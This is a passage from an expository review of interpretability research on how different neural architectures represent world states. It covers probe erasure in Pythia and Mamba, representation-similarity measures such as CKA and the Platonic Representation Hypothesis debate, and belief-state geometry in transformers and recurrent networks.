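2. Delete its direction from every activation vector. If there are more than two possible states, delete all the directions the probe uses.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance, or until the number of deleted directions reaches a set limit.
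5. Delete all the collected directions from the running network at once and measure how well it does the task.
6. Do the same with an equal number of random directions.

The name comes from the second step, which projects the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors that the probe maps to zero. The comparison with random directions is needed because removing a large part of any layer damages the network.

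On Parity, this procedure gave a different result from deleting a single direction. At the layer where the probe was most accurate, deleting the probe's direction removed 3.6% of Pythia-160M's above-chance accuracy and 0.02% of Mamba-130M's. At nearly every layer of both models, deleting that direction reduced accuracy no more than deleting a random one. Repeated deletion removed 71% of Pythia's above-chance accuracy and 89% of Mamba's, while deleting random subspaces of the same size removed 2.4% and 1.3%. Both models therefore depend heavily on the parts of the activations from which linear probes can read parity, although Mamba had appeared not to when only one direction was deleted.

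But the erasure was incomplete. Jiang erased at most 256 directions, and Mamba almost always reached that limit. A new probe could still read parity with 63.5% accuracy from Mamba and 53.8% from Pythia, where guessing gives 50%. Across both models and two tasks, probe accuracy fell to chance before the limit in only 4 of 16 runs. The losses also varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.35 for Pythia and 0.19 for Mamba, so the difference between 0.71 and 0.89 does not show that Mamba depends more on the state.

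The separation was less clear on Dyck. Erasure reduced Pythia's performance by 0.92, but erasing random subspaces also reduced it by 0.42, because the 256 erased directions are a third of the model's 768. For Mamba, the reductions were 0.71 and 0.10.

The four-layer networks again appeared to differ by architecture on Parity. Erasure removed 94.5% of the transformer's above-chance accuracy and 97.2% of Mamba-2's, but only 46.4% of Mamba's. However, Mamba's standard deviation was 39.6 points, and Jiang does not interpret the result as an effect of architecture. Four seeds are too few for a seed baseline when individual networks differ this much.

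An interchange intervention can test whether an activation is sufficient, rather than necessary, to produce a model's answer. Jiang ran Mamba-130M on two strings with different answers and copied the activation at one position from the first run into the second, just before the last block. This moved the second run's output 97.5% of the way to the first's on Parity and 98.4% on Dyck. The copied activation was therefore nearly enough to determine the answer, even though the last block still had access to the rest of the second string.

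What a probe can read can also differ from what the network uses when the architecture is held fixed. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports that probes can read the depth, the most recent open bracket, and the distance between brackets from transformers trained on bracket strings, but that these signals have different causal roles.

### Layer profiles that change with the task

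Jiang originally claimed that architectures differ in the layers at which the state becomes readable. On Parity and S3, the state appeared to become readable suddenly in the last layer of recurrent networks and Mambas, but gradually across the layers of transformers. On Dyck, the depth became readable at once in the transformer and took longer in the others. The table gives the mean and standard deviation, over four seeds, of rescaled probe accuracy at one informative layer for each task.

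| Architecture | Parity, third of four layers | S3, third of four layers | Dyck, first of four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.659 ± 0.288 | 0.455 ± 0.049 | 0.993 ± 0.004 |
| Mamba | 0.454 ± 0.099 | 0.555 ± 0.032 | 0.811 ± 0.093 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.431 ± 0.081 | 0.442 ± 0.027 | 0.829 ± 0.069 |
| LSTM | 0.203 ± 0.018 | 0.263 ± 0.079 | 0.732 ± 0.066 |
| GRU | 0.819 ± 0.362 | 0.841 ± 0.319 | 0.942 ± 0.063 |

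The averages for Parity and Dyck fit the description fairly well, apart from the GRU, whose state tends to become readable early on all three tasks. But individual transformers range from 0.266 to 0.951 on Parity, so some resemble an LSTM more than other transformers. On S3, the transformer and Mamba-2 have almost the same profile at every layer, and Mamba is ahead of both.

The comparison also depends on which layer is reported for each architecture. The first version of *Refit the Probe* reported the layer with the highest probe accuracy, but on Dyck several layers tie at 100%, so which one counts as best depends on small accidents. The revision reports the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. By this rule, all five architectures need all four layers on Parity and S3, and they differ only on Dyck. The revision therefore presents the swap as an observation, no longer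 as a result.

The observation about Dyck has better support. On a similar task with brackets in real Python code, probe accuracy came within one point of its peak after 55% of the layers in Pythia-160M and 83% in Mamba-130M. Jiang probed versions with about 1.4 billion parameters without fine-tuning, and bracket depth was most readable at layer 3 of 24 in Pythia and layer 24 of 49 in Mamba. These models barely represented Parity or S3, so probing them could not test the observation about those tasks.

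Jiang first explained the swap by the kind of computation each task involves. Parity and S3 need only a running value that each token updates, whereas Dyck involves a stack, the list of brackets still open. S3 helped rule out another explanation, that the swap depends on whether input order matters. Order matters in S3 but not in Parity, yet the two tasks seemed to behave alike. For the revision, Jiang wrote down predictions for three new tasks before training any networks on them. The score was high if the state became readable in early layers. A prediction counted as correct only if it held for both the transformer and Mamba.

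- Addition with carrying, in base 4: predicted below 0.50, but the transformer scored 0.94 and Mamba 1.00.
- Three counters that restart after reaching 2: predicted below 0.50. Mamba scored 0.37, but the transformer 0.52.
- The second most recent open bracket: predicted above 0.60. The transformer scored 0.65, but Mamba 0.59.

None of the three predictions succeeded, though two missed narrowly, and Jiang withdrew the explanation.

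A further experiment held the architecture and inputs fixed and changed only the training target. Some networks learned to output the type of the most recent open bracket, and others the number of open brackets. Jiang then probed all of them for the type, on strings where neither the count of each bracket nor the last four tokens revealed it. At the third layer, the probe was right 96.1% of the time for transformers trained on the type and 54.3% for those trained on the number of open brackets. For Mamba, the figures were 80.4% and 50.3%. The training objective made a much larger difference than the architecture did in this experiment.

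This result did not carry over to models with 1.4 billion parameters. A first trial nearly led to a false finding about architecture, because the probe was close to chance on a Pythia model but 80.8% accurate on a Mamba model, and the two had not learned their task equally well. When Jiang compared checkpoints with similar task accuracy, the probe reached 84% to 86% on Pythia and 85% to 87% on Mamba. Of all the controls in the paper, matching task performance most directly affected a conclusion about architecture.

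### Tools for models other than transformers

Most software for inspecting networks is built for transformers, so controlled comparisons between architectures take a lot of work. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that many techniques do not directly apply to Mamba or to RWKV, another recurrent language model that can train on long texts in parallel. It lists several open questions, including how recurrent states store information and how to trace a causal effect from one state update to the next.

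*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), from EleutherAI, tested three interpretability methods on the recurrent networks Mamba and RWKV and found that most of them work. The first steers a model by adding to its activations the average difference between activations on examples with and without some behaviour. The second, the tuned lens, uses linear probes to extract a prediction of the next token from intermediate layers. The third looks for correct answers inside models that have learned to give wrong ones. Some of these methods improve when they use the compressed state that a recurrent network carries forward. That helps people who want to control a model, but people comparing architectures then have to decide whether to use the method that suits each network best or the same method for all.

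*One Lens, Many Worlds* (Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common interface, WorldModelLens, for the simulators used in reinforcement learning and robotics. Every model has to provide four functions, which encode an observation, advance the internal state, return the initial state and sample from the model's distribution over possible codes. It can also declare optional parts, such as an image decoder or a reward predictor. An experimenter can then write a probe or an intervention once and apply it to Dreamer, which carries a recurrent state, to IRIS, which runs a transformer over discrete tokens, or to I-JEPA, which predicts representations of missing parts of an image.

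The interface makes it easier to run the same analysis on different architectures, but the experimenter still has to decide whether the vectors it returns are comparable. For example, it might return a recurrent network's state and a transformer's activation at the latest token.

So far, Challagundla and colleagues have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA. At each of four layers, they compared the image patches that received the most attention with those that most influenced the prediction according to a gradient-based measure. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and at three of the layers the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. The software is at an early stage, and some of its models are re-implementations rather than the published networks with their original weights. Comparisons between Dreamer and other families are in progress.

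## Similarity scores and the claim that models converge

A similarity score is a single number for how alike two networks' activations are when both are given the same inputs. Unlike a probe, it does not require the experimenter to decide in advance which variable to look for. Some researchers have concluded from such scores that capable networks of all kinds converge on one representation of the world, in which case architecture would have little influence. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends on which differences each one does not measure.

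### Centred kernel alignment

CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compares how two networks arrange the same inputs. Write the activations of one network as a matrix X, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron, and those of the other network as Y. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

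CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, so it is a table of how similar the inputs are to each other in the first network. Multiplying the matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and adding up the results gives exactly ‖YᵀX‖². CKA is therefore the cosine between two tables of pairwise similarities. The two networks can have different numbers of neurons, and no neuron in one has to correspond to a neuron in the other.

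Rotating the activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged. Stretching a single axis does not. Suppose one network places four inputs at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and another places them at the same corners with the first coordinate multiplied by three. XᵀX then has 4 and 4 on its diagonal, YᵀY has 36 and 4, YᵀX has 12 and 4, and all other entries are zero. This gives

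CKA = (12² + 4²) / (√(4² + 4²) × √(36² + 4²)) = 160 / 204.9 ≈ 0.78.

No information differs between the two networks, and the weights of the next layer could undo the stretch.

If a third network keeps the long side of this rectangle but sets the second coordinate to zero, the four corners collapse into two points, and the network no longer distinguishes the inputs within each pair. Yet CKA between the rectangle and its flattened version is 0.99. CKA gives most weight to the directions along which the activations vary most, so this substantive difference lowers the score by less than 0.01, while the earlier, trivial one lowered it by 0.22.

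Kornblith and colleagues favored this weighting because networks that start from different random weights develop similar directions of greatest variation, and because in the linear case gradient descent learns along those directions first. Their argument is good for studying how networks learn, but it is less convincing for world models, where a variable that accounts for little of the variance, such as whose turn it is, may be essential.

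Ordinary training can produce the kind of stretch in the example. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, trained linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. They compared pairs of runs with different initial weights and training samples, and counted a pair as agreeing if its CKA was within 0.01 of 1. Under plain gradient descent, none of the 48 pairs agreed at any finite sample size. The initial weights determine the stretch, and more data does not remove it. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upward. At these sizes, the activations occupied nearly the same subspace under every training procedure. Two networks of one architecture can therefore have a CKA below 1 because nothing in their training fixed the scale of each direction.

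### Procrustes, neighbours and stitching

Procrustes alignment centres both sets of activations, scales them to the same overall size, and rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible. The remaining squared distance measures how much they differ. Like CKA, it treats networks as equivalent if they differ only by rotation and overall scale. If the experimenter allows any linear map instead of a rotation, the procedure becomes linear regression, and a rectangle can be fitted exactly to a square. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, also ignores invertible linear maps, so it needs more inputs than neurons.

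The mutual nearest neighbours score doesn't compare distances directly. For each input i, the experimenter lists the k closest inputs in network A and the k closest in network B, then averages the proportion that the lists have in common:

mKNN = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

A score of 1 does not correspond to any equivalence on the ladder. A nonlinear distortion that preserves the order of all distances leaves the score at 1, while a linear stretch can lower it by changing which inputs are closest to each other.

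Model stitching feeds the activations of A at some layer through a small trained map into the later layers of B. If the combined network does the task about as well as B, then B's later layers can use A's activations in place of B's own. With a linear map, this tests whether the two representations are equivalent up to a linear map. It also tests their causal role, which the other measures ignore. However, the map may learn part of the task itself, much as an unrestricted alignment map can. The test also needs to run in both directions, because A may hold distinctions that B lacks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) reports that earlier stitching experiments succeeded at early and middle layers but failed at late ones.

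The table applies each measure to the square, the rectangle and the flattened rectangle.

| Measure | What it ignores | Square and rectangle | Rectangle and flattened rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA (1 if identical) | Rotation and overall scale | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Procrustes, remaining squared distance (0 if identical) | Rotation and overall scale | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Linear regression, share of the rectangle's variance explained | Invertible linear maps of the other shape | 1 | 0.90 |
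| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | Changes that keep each input's neighbours | 1 | 0.75 on average |
| Stitching with a linear map | Linear maps, and whatever the later layers do not use | Works | Fails if the later layers need the lost coordinate |

Both CKA and Procrustes rank the pair in which information was lost as the more similar one. The neighbour score orders the pairs correctly here only because k is 2. With k = 1 it would not detect the flattening, since each corner's nearest neighbour stays the same.

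In real networks, many features can share overlapping sets of neurons, an arrangement called superposition. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that superposition can distort standard alignment scores.

### Transformers and recurrent networks on the same tasks

*Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a benchmark presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses CKA to compare two-layer transformers, LSTMs and GRUs of matched capacity. The networks are tested on five synthetic tasks from modular arithmetic, formal languages and associative retrieval (recalling an item from its cue). For every pair of architectures, the paper reports CKA between all layers, averaged over eight seeds, along with seed baselines, linear probes and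 a normalised convergence index that is higher when the two architectures agree more closely.

LSTMs and GRUs consistently resembled each other more than either resembled the transformer. The difference was especially clear on Dyck-2, the bracket task, where the index was 0.90 between the LSTM and the GRU and 0.55 to 0.68 between either of them and the transformer.

These figures may overstate the dependence on architecture, because the recurrent networks did substantially better at the tasks than the transformers under the benchmark's fixed training protocol. Part of the gap may reflect what the transformers failed to learn, and a protocol tuned for transformers might have narrowed the gap.

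CKA between architectures was also moderate on the benchmark when all the networks performed near chance. Networks that have not learned a task can still resemble each other because they receive the same inputs. On the line of five positions, for example, two networks that stored only the latest move would both group the histories by that move. Their CKA would be high, although neither could locate the agent. The benchmark paper therefore recommends reading CKA together with task performance, probe accuracy and seed baselines.

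Experimenters also cannot reuse a seed baseline from one training set-up in another. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), networks that differed only in their seeds were more similar to each other when they learned several tasks instead of one.

Networks that forecast physical and mathematical systems show a similar division by family. *A Comparative Empirical Study of Relative Embedding Alignment* describes each input by its similarity to a fixed set of anchor inputs, which removes differences in rotation and scale. Recurrent networks aligned strongly with each other, while transformers aligned least with other architectures. Echo state networks, which train only the output layer and leave the recurrent weights random, aligned less well on several chaotic systems. Higher alignment generally went with lower forecasting error, so differences in competence may again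 explain some of the pattern.

All these scores compare activations at fixed points and leave out the rule that takes a recurrent network from one state to the next. Dynamical similarity analysis compares those rules. *Dynamical similarity analysis uniquely captures how computations develop in RNNs* (2024) reports that the method identifies behaviourally relevant representations in recurrent networks more reliably than Procrustes or CKA. The paper's results also suggest that Mamba, unlike the other recurrent networks, may not need to change its recurrent dynamics to learn a task, because its hidden state is already expressive. Comparing activations alone could miss this difference.

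### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that networks with different architectures, training data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, the world determines the structure of a good world model, and architecture matters less as networks improve.

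The main evidence came from comparing vision models that processed images with language models that processed the captions. The mutual nearest neighbours score measured how similarly the two arranged the image-caption pairs, and this score increased with the capability of the language model. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the result was much weaker under CKA, where Huh and colleagues themselves described only a "very weak trend".

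In 2026, several groups re-examined the evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that wider and deeper networks obtain higher scores even when they have nothing in common. To measure the effect of width, an experimenter can shuffle the inputs of one network, so that each image is paired with a random caption. Shi and colleagues give a formula for the average CKA over all such shuffles:

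expected CKA = √(P_X P_Y) / (n − 1).

P is the effective number of directions along which the activations vary. If the variances along the separate directions are v₁, v₂ and so on, then P = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …). P is 2 for the square and 1.22 for the rectangle, so with n = 4 the expected score is 0.52, which makes the correct pairing's score of 0.78 look much less impressive.

The same problem affects real networks with many neurons when the experimenter uses few inputs. By this formula, two independent sets of random vectors score about 0.5 when there are as many dimensions as inputs, and nearly 0.9 when there are eight times as many. The model pairs that Gröger and colleagues examined had between 0.19 and 8 dimensions per input. Trained activations vary along fewer directions than random vectors, so their baseline is lower, but it is not zero. For neighbour overlap, the baseline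 is k/(n − 1) at any width, which is about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs.

Depth inflates similarity scores, even between unrelated networks, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Two networks with 30 layers each provide 900 chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by calibration. They shuffle the inputs of one network in the same way at all layers, recompute the reported maximum, and repeat this many times. From the resulting distribution they take a threshold τ that unrelated networks would exceed at most 5% of the time. If s is the observed score and 1 its highest possible value, the calibrated score is

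s_cal = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ)).

The square and the rectangle fail this test. A third of the possible pairings of their corners give the full 0.78, so their calibrated score is 0. Four inputs are too few to show that the networks are similar.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images, and measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. Calibration lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but left it near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. A version of CKA that uses only small distances showed no alignment after calibration. With more capable language models, the two models' representations matched more closely in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Gröger and colleagues called this weaker claim the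 Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Aristotle's interest in relations between things.

However, greater width may bring real agreement between models as well as spurious agreement. Bangachev and colleagues propose that a network represents an object as a sum of directions that stand for its attributes. On their account, a wider network has room to keep these directions closer to perpendicular, so they interfere less and the representation follows the shared attributes more closely. They tested 30 models and found that the attribute directions overlapped less in higher dimensions, though the raw activations did not.

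### Does calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can make the CKA trend disappear. The baseline of CKA differs between layers because some layers vary along more directions than others. When an experimenter calibrates the maximum over all layers, the layers with the highest baseline determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers where the two networks are most alike. If that baseline rises faster with model size than the real similarity, the calibrated trend can weaken or reverse.

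They tested this on four families of language models, comparing them with the 17 vision models that Gröger and colleagues had used. The table shows the average rank correlation between CKA and language model size, where 1 means that CKA always rises with size.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
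| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the baseline grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score grew by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters while the threshold grew by only 0.006, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

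This is a fair criticism of the calibrated maximum, but it does not establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the trend in LLaMA-1, but the trend reversed to −0.88. Even the neighbour score is weak support for a general law, because its correlation with model size can change sign with the preprocessing. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the correlation was 0.84 with the original study's preprocessing, which clips extreme values, and −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled the activations to unit length.

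Similarity scores also depend on the number of inputs. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that neighbour overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs, and concluded that the shared structure is only coarse. Shi and colleagues reply that the ten nearest of 16,384 images are much closer together than the ten nearest of 256, so the test becomes finer as the set grows. In their own measurements, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 over this range, but rose from about twice the value expected by chance to about fourteen times. The overlap stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours compared grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

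Overlap at a fixed k hardly fell for pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Models with the same architecture and training data thus represent both fine and coarse distinctions similarly, whereas a vision model and a language model are similar mainly in the coarse ones. Because the vision and language models differ in data, objective and modality, this comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

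### Relations without distances

Neighbour overlap is local and compares which inputs are related, while CKA is global and compares how strongly they are related. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these two differences. Its global counterpart to neighbour overlap uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all inputs with the least total length. The score is the proportion of links that appear in both networks' trees, regardless of their lengths.

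After calibration, this score was significant for all 204 model pairs and generally increased with model size. It also correlated at 0.968 with the neighbour score. You and colleagues then required the shared links to have similar lengths as well, and gave each link (i, j) the weight

w = exp(−|log D_X(i, j) − log D_Y(i, j)| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two networks, rescaled to be comparable. This τ sets how much disagreement the score tolerates and has nothing to do with the calibration threshold. At τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.39. Alignment fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees, and at τ = 0.01 to about 6% for both. A stricter weight has to lower the score, so the more informative result is that the increase with model size also flattened. You and colleagues conclude that structure converges at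 both scales but geometry much less, which challenges the restriction to local neighbourhoods.

Their global score may largely reflect local agreement. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links shared between the trees of vision and language models. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance, but no trend with model size has been established. The evidence that models agree about neighbours is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that they agree about the overall layout.

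Two networks could rank all distances in the same order and differ only in the sizes of those distances, a fairly harmless difference in format. Shi and colleagues show that two training objectives can produce exactly this result in a simple mathematical model. For the pretrained vision and language models, though, a flexible curve relating the two sets of distances explained almost none of the difference that remained after a straight-line fit. The differences were mostly irregular, so these networks do not share the same underlying geometry with the distances rescaled.

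### Similarity before training

Usama and Chang found that training made language models less alike, whereas it should make them more alike if networks converge by learning about the world. They gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to randomly initialised versions of the same models. Average CKA between models was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after it. They attribute the initial similarity to features that transformers share, such as causal masks and residual streams, and suggest that training makes the networks less alike as each develops its own computations.

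The width problem affects these numbers, because the models have well over a thousand dimensions and the study did not calibrate its CKA scores. Neighbour overlap, which avoids that problem, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). In the trained models, CKA was 0.000 at the embeddings and 0.944 in the middle layers, so the average depends heavily on which layers it includes.

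A high similarity score before training does not show that the networks already share a world model. Two randomly initialised Othello networks could represent games similarly merely because they receive the same move lists. Training might then replace these representations with ones based on the board, which could lower the networks' CKA even if both had learned the same model of the board. High scores before training therefore weaken raw similarity as evidence of convergence, but a fall in CKA during training does not prove that the world models diverge.

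Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). The pattern was reversed on mathematics problems. Agreement was high in the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly (0.875) and low in the layers after that point (0.274). Models may therefore process their inputs similarly but compute their answers differently, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that similarity is a sign of understanding.

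### Alignment and content

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem to raise a philosophical objection that would remain even if every score agreed. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents dogs, or dogs and badly lit horses, or a pattern of light on the retina. Similarly, even if two networks arrange their inputs identically, that does not determine what the arrangement represents.

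Landau and Keren hold that what a state represents depends partly on its function, meaning what the rest of the system does with it. Some philosophers derive this function from evolutionary history, which would exclude language models. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's view that learning can also supply it. They accept that models may converge on similar useful structures, but deny that this alone shows that models converge on the structure of reality.

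The objection applies to similarity scores more than to the study of world models in general. In an Othello network, a direction that tracks a black disc on some square also tracks the moves that put it there. Unlike a similarity score, an intervention can at least partly separate the disc from the moves, as in Li and colleagues' tests on boards that no legal game can reach.

Usama and Chang's results show why researchers need to test separately whether models use the information they share. A probe trained on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly was 66% accurate on other models, while always guessing the more common outcome was 62.9% accurate. Deleting the corresponding directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers, depending on the selection of problems. This does not prove that the models ignore the shared information, since deletion can leave some of it in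 other directions, but its presence alone does not show that they use it.

### What the dispute implies about architecture

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis covers all architectures, but the experiments at the centre of the dispute hardly vary the architecture. All 17 vision models and all the language models are transformers. The 204 pairs differ in modality, training data, objective and size. If the models in a pair represent the same inputs as neighbours, the cause could be the world, the shared architecture or both, and neither calibration nor a better similarity score can separate these explanations. Separating them would require comparing pairs of capable networks that have different architectures but the same training data with pairs that differ only in their seeds.

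A shared architecture does not guarantee similarity either. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models using a version of CKA that corrects for chance similarity. Two Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters reached a maximum of 0.91. Between models from different families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia, the maximum was only about 0.2. All of these are transformers, so architecture in the broad sense cannot explain the gap. The post covers only five pairs of small models, but the difference is large.

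Bangachev and colleagues propose a way in which architecture could affect the distances between inputs without affecting which attributes a network represents. In their model, the activation for an input x is

f(x) = A(z ⊙ m) + noise,

where z lists which attributes x has, m gives the strength of each, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the directions that encode the attributes. Only z is the same for all networks. The strengths and directions depend on architecture and training, which would explain why neighbours agree better than distances do. If this is right, much of the dependence on architecture is like the stretch from a square to a rectangle.

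To test their model, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that represent each activation with a few features from a large dictionary. These features often aligned better across vision and language models than the original activations did. Wang, Ge and colleagues likewise report that most such features are similar in a transformer and a Mamba language model. However, Bangachev and colleagues assume that z does not depend on the network, so their model cannot rule out that some architectures miss attributes altogether.

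The choice of inputs can also hide such differences. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports that, among the vision models it compared, those with the lowest capacity aligned most closely under CKA, and it attributes this to their having room only for broad categories. When the images showed only breeds of dog, broad categories no longer raised the scores, and differences between architectures became visible. Similarly, two Othello networks might score highly over whole games because both separate openings from endgames. A more demanding test would use positions with equal numbers of discs, where a high score would require the networks to represent the discs' locations similarly.

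## What accurate prediction requires of any architecture

Similarity scores can show that two networks agree, but they don't explain why networks with different architectures should agree. The main argument for expecting agreement is that the data determine the smallest set of distinctions a perfect predictor needs, whatever its architecture. Such a predictor must eventually treat two histories differently if they lead to different futures, but it loses nothing by treating them alike if they lead to the same futures.

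### Histories and their futures

Let Pr(future | w) stand for the probabilities of all possible continuations after a history w. Two histories w and w′ belong to the same class if

Pr(future | w) = Pr(future | w′)

for every continuation, however long. An ideal predictor may make further distinctions, such as counting the moves so far, but it can't merge two classes. On the line of five positions, each class contains the move lists that end at one position. Code (c), which records only the edges and the middle, merges three of these classes, although it predicts the next move perfectly well.

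Often the data don't reveal the state of the world for certain. The standard model of this situation is a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which an unobserved state changes at random and emits tokens. The best an observer can do is to hold a belief state, a probability for each hidden state given the tokens so far. Write the belief as a row vector η, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and moving from state i to state j. When token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

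η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1),

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability that the old belief gave to x.

Take two hidden states, A and B. State A emits "0" with probability 0.8 and state B with probability 0.3, and otherwise they emit "1". After each token, the hidden state persists with probability 0.9. An observer who starts from even odds and receives a "0" should believe in A with probability

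(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73.

The state may then switch, which lowers the figure to 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.68. A second "0" raises it to

(0.68 × 0.8) / (0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The order of the symbols also matters. The probability of A is 0.38 after "0" and then "1", but 0.51 after "1" and then "0", so a network that only counted the zeros would predict less well. These probabilities depend only on the process, so any transformer or LSTM that predicts it perfectly has to distinguish 0.38 from 0.51.

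### The fractal in the residual stream

The theory behind this argument is computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used it to predict what the inside of a transformer should look like, and then trained one.

Their main test was the Mess3 process, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states and three tokens, one matched to each state. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to another, then emits the token matched to the state it is now in with probability 0.85. A belief about which state the process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new token moves the point, and the points for all possible token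 histories form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 64-dimensional activations and a context of ten tokens to predict the next token. They fitted a linear map with a constant term, b ≈ Wa + c, from the last layer's activation a to the ideal observer's belief b. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely.

Several controls support this result. The structure emerged only gradually during training, and the map's error shrank as prediction improved. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When Shai and colleagues assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs but kept the overall fractal the same, the fitted map sent every input to the centre of the triangle.

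Mess3 is an easy case for the theory in one respect, because the correct next-token probabilities determine the observer's belief. If p is the belief in one of the states, the probability that this state's token comes next is 0.11 + 0.66p, which can be solved for p. Any network with accurate output must therefore distinguish all the belief states in its last layer. The linear format is still a real finding, because accurate output does not guarantee it.

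The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), is a harder test. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are equal. For an observer who knows the phase of the cycle, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Many of the 36 belief states therefore share a next-token prediction with other states, but the trained transformer still distinguished them. Distances between belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in the corresponding distances between represented beliefs, while distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31%.

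But Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they joined the activations of all layers into one vector, because no single layer contained it in linear form. An experimenter who probed only the last layer, as in the Mess3 test, would have concluded that the transformer lacked the belief state.

Later evidence from a large language model follows the same division. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports that linear probes can read an HMM's belief states from Qwen3.5-9B, an off-the-shelf model, as it reads sequences from that HMM. The probes did much better on the real belief states than on random or shuffled ones. A probe trained on one version of an HMM also worked on versions with similar parameters but did poorly on dissimilar ones. For every process except Mess3, the belief state could be recovered more accurately from the activations than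 from the correct next-token probabilities. Mess3 alone is therefore weak evidence that networks represent more than the next token.

### Recurrent networks on the same processes

If the data determine the belief states, recurrent networks should represent them too. Keenan Pepper's 2024 hackathon submission, *RNNs represent belief state geometry in their hidden states*, was the first to report that they do, using the processes from Shai and colleagues' experiments. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) cites Pepper's submission as its evidence that the geometry is universal across deep networks, but one short project is limited support for such a broad claim.

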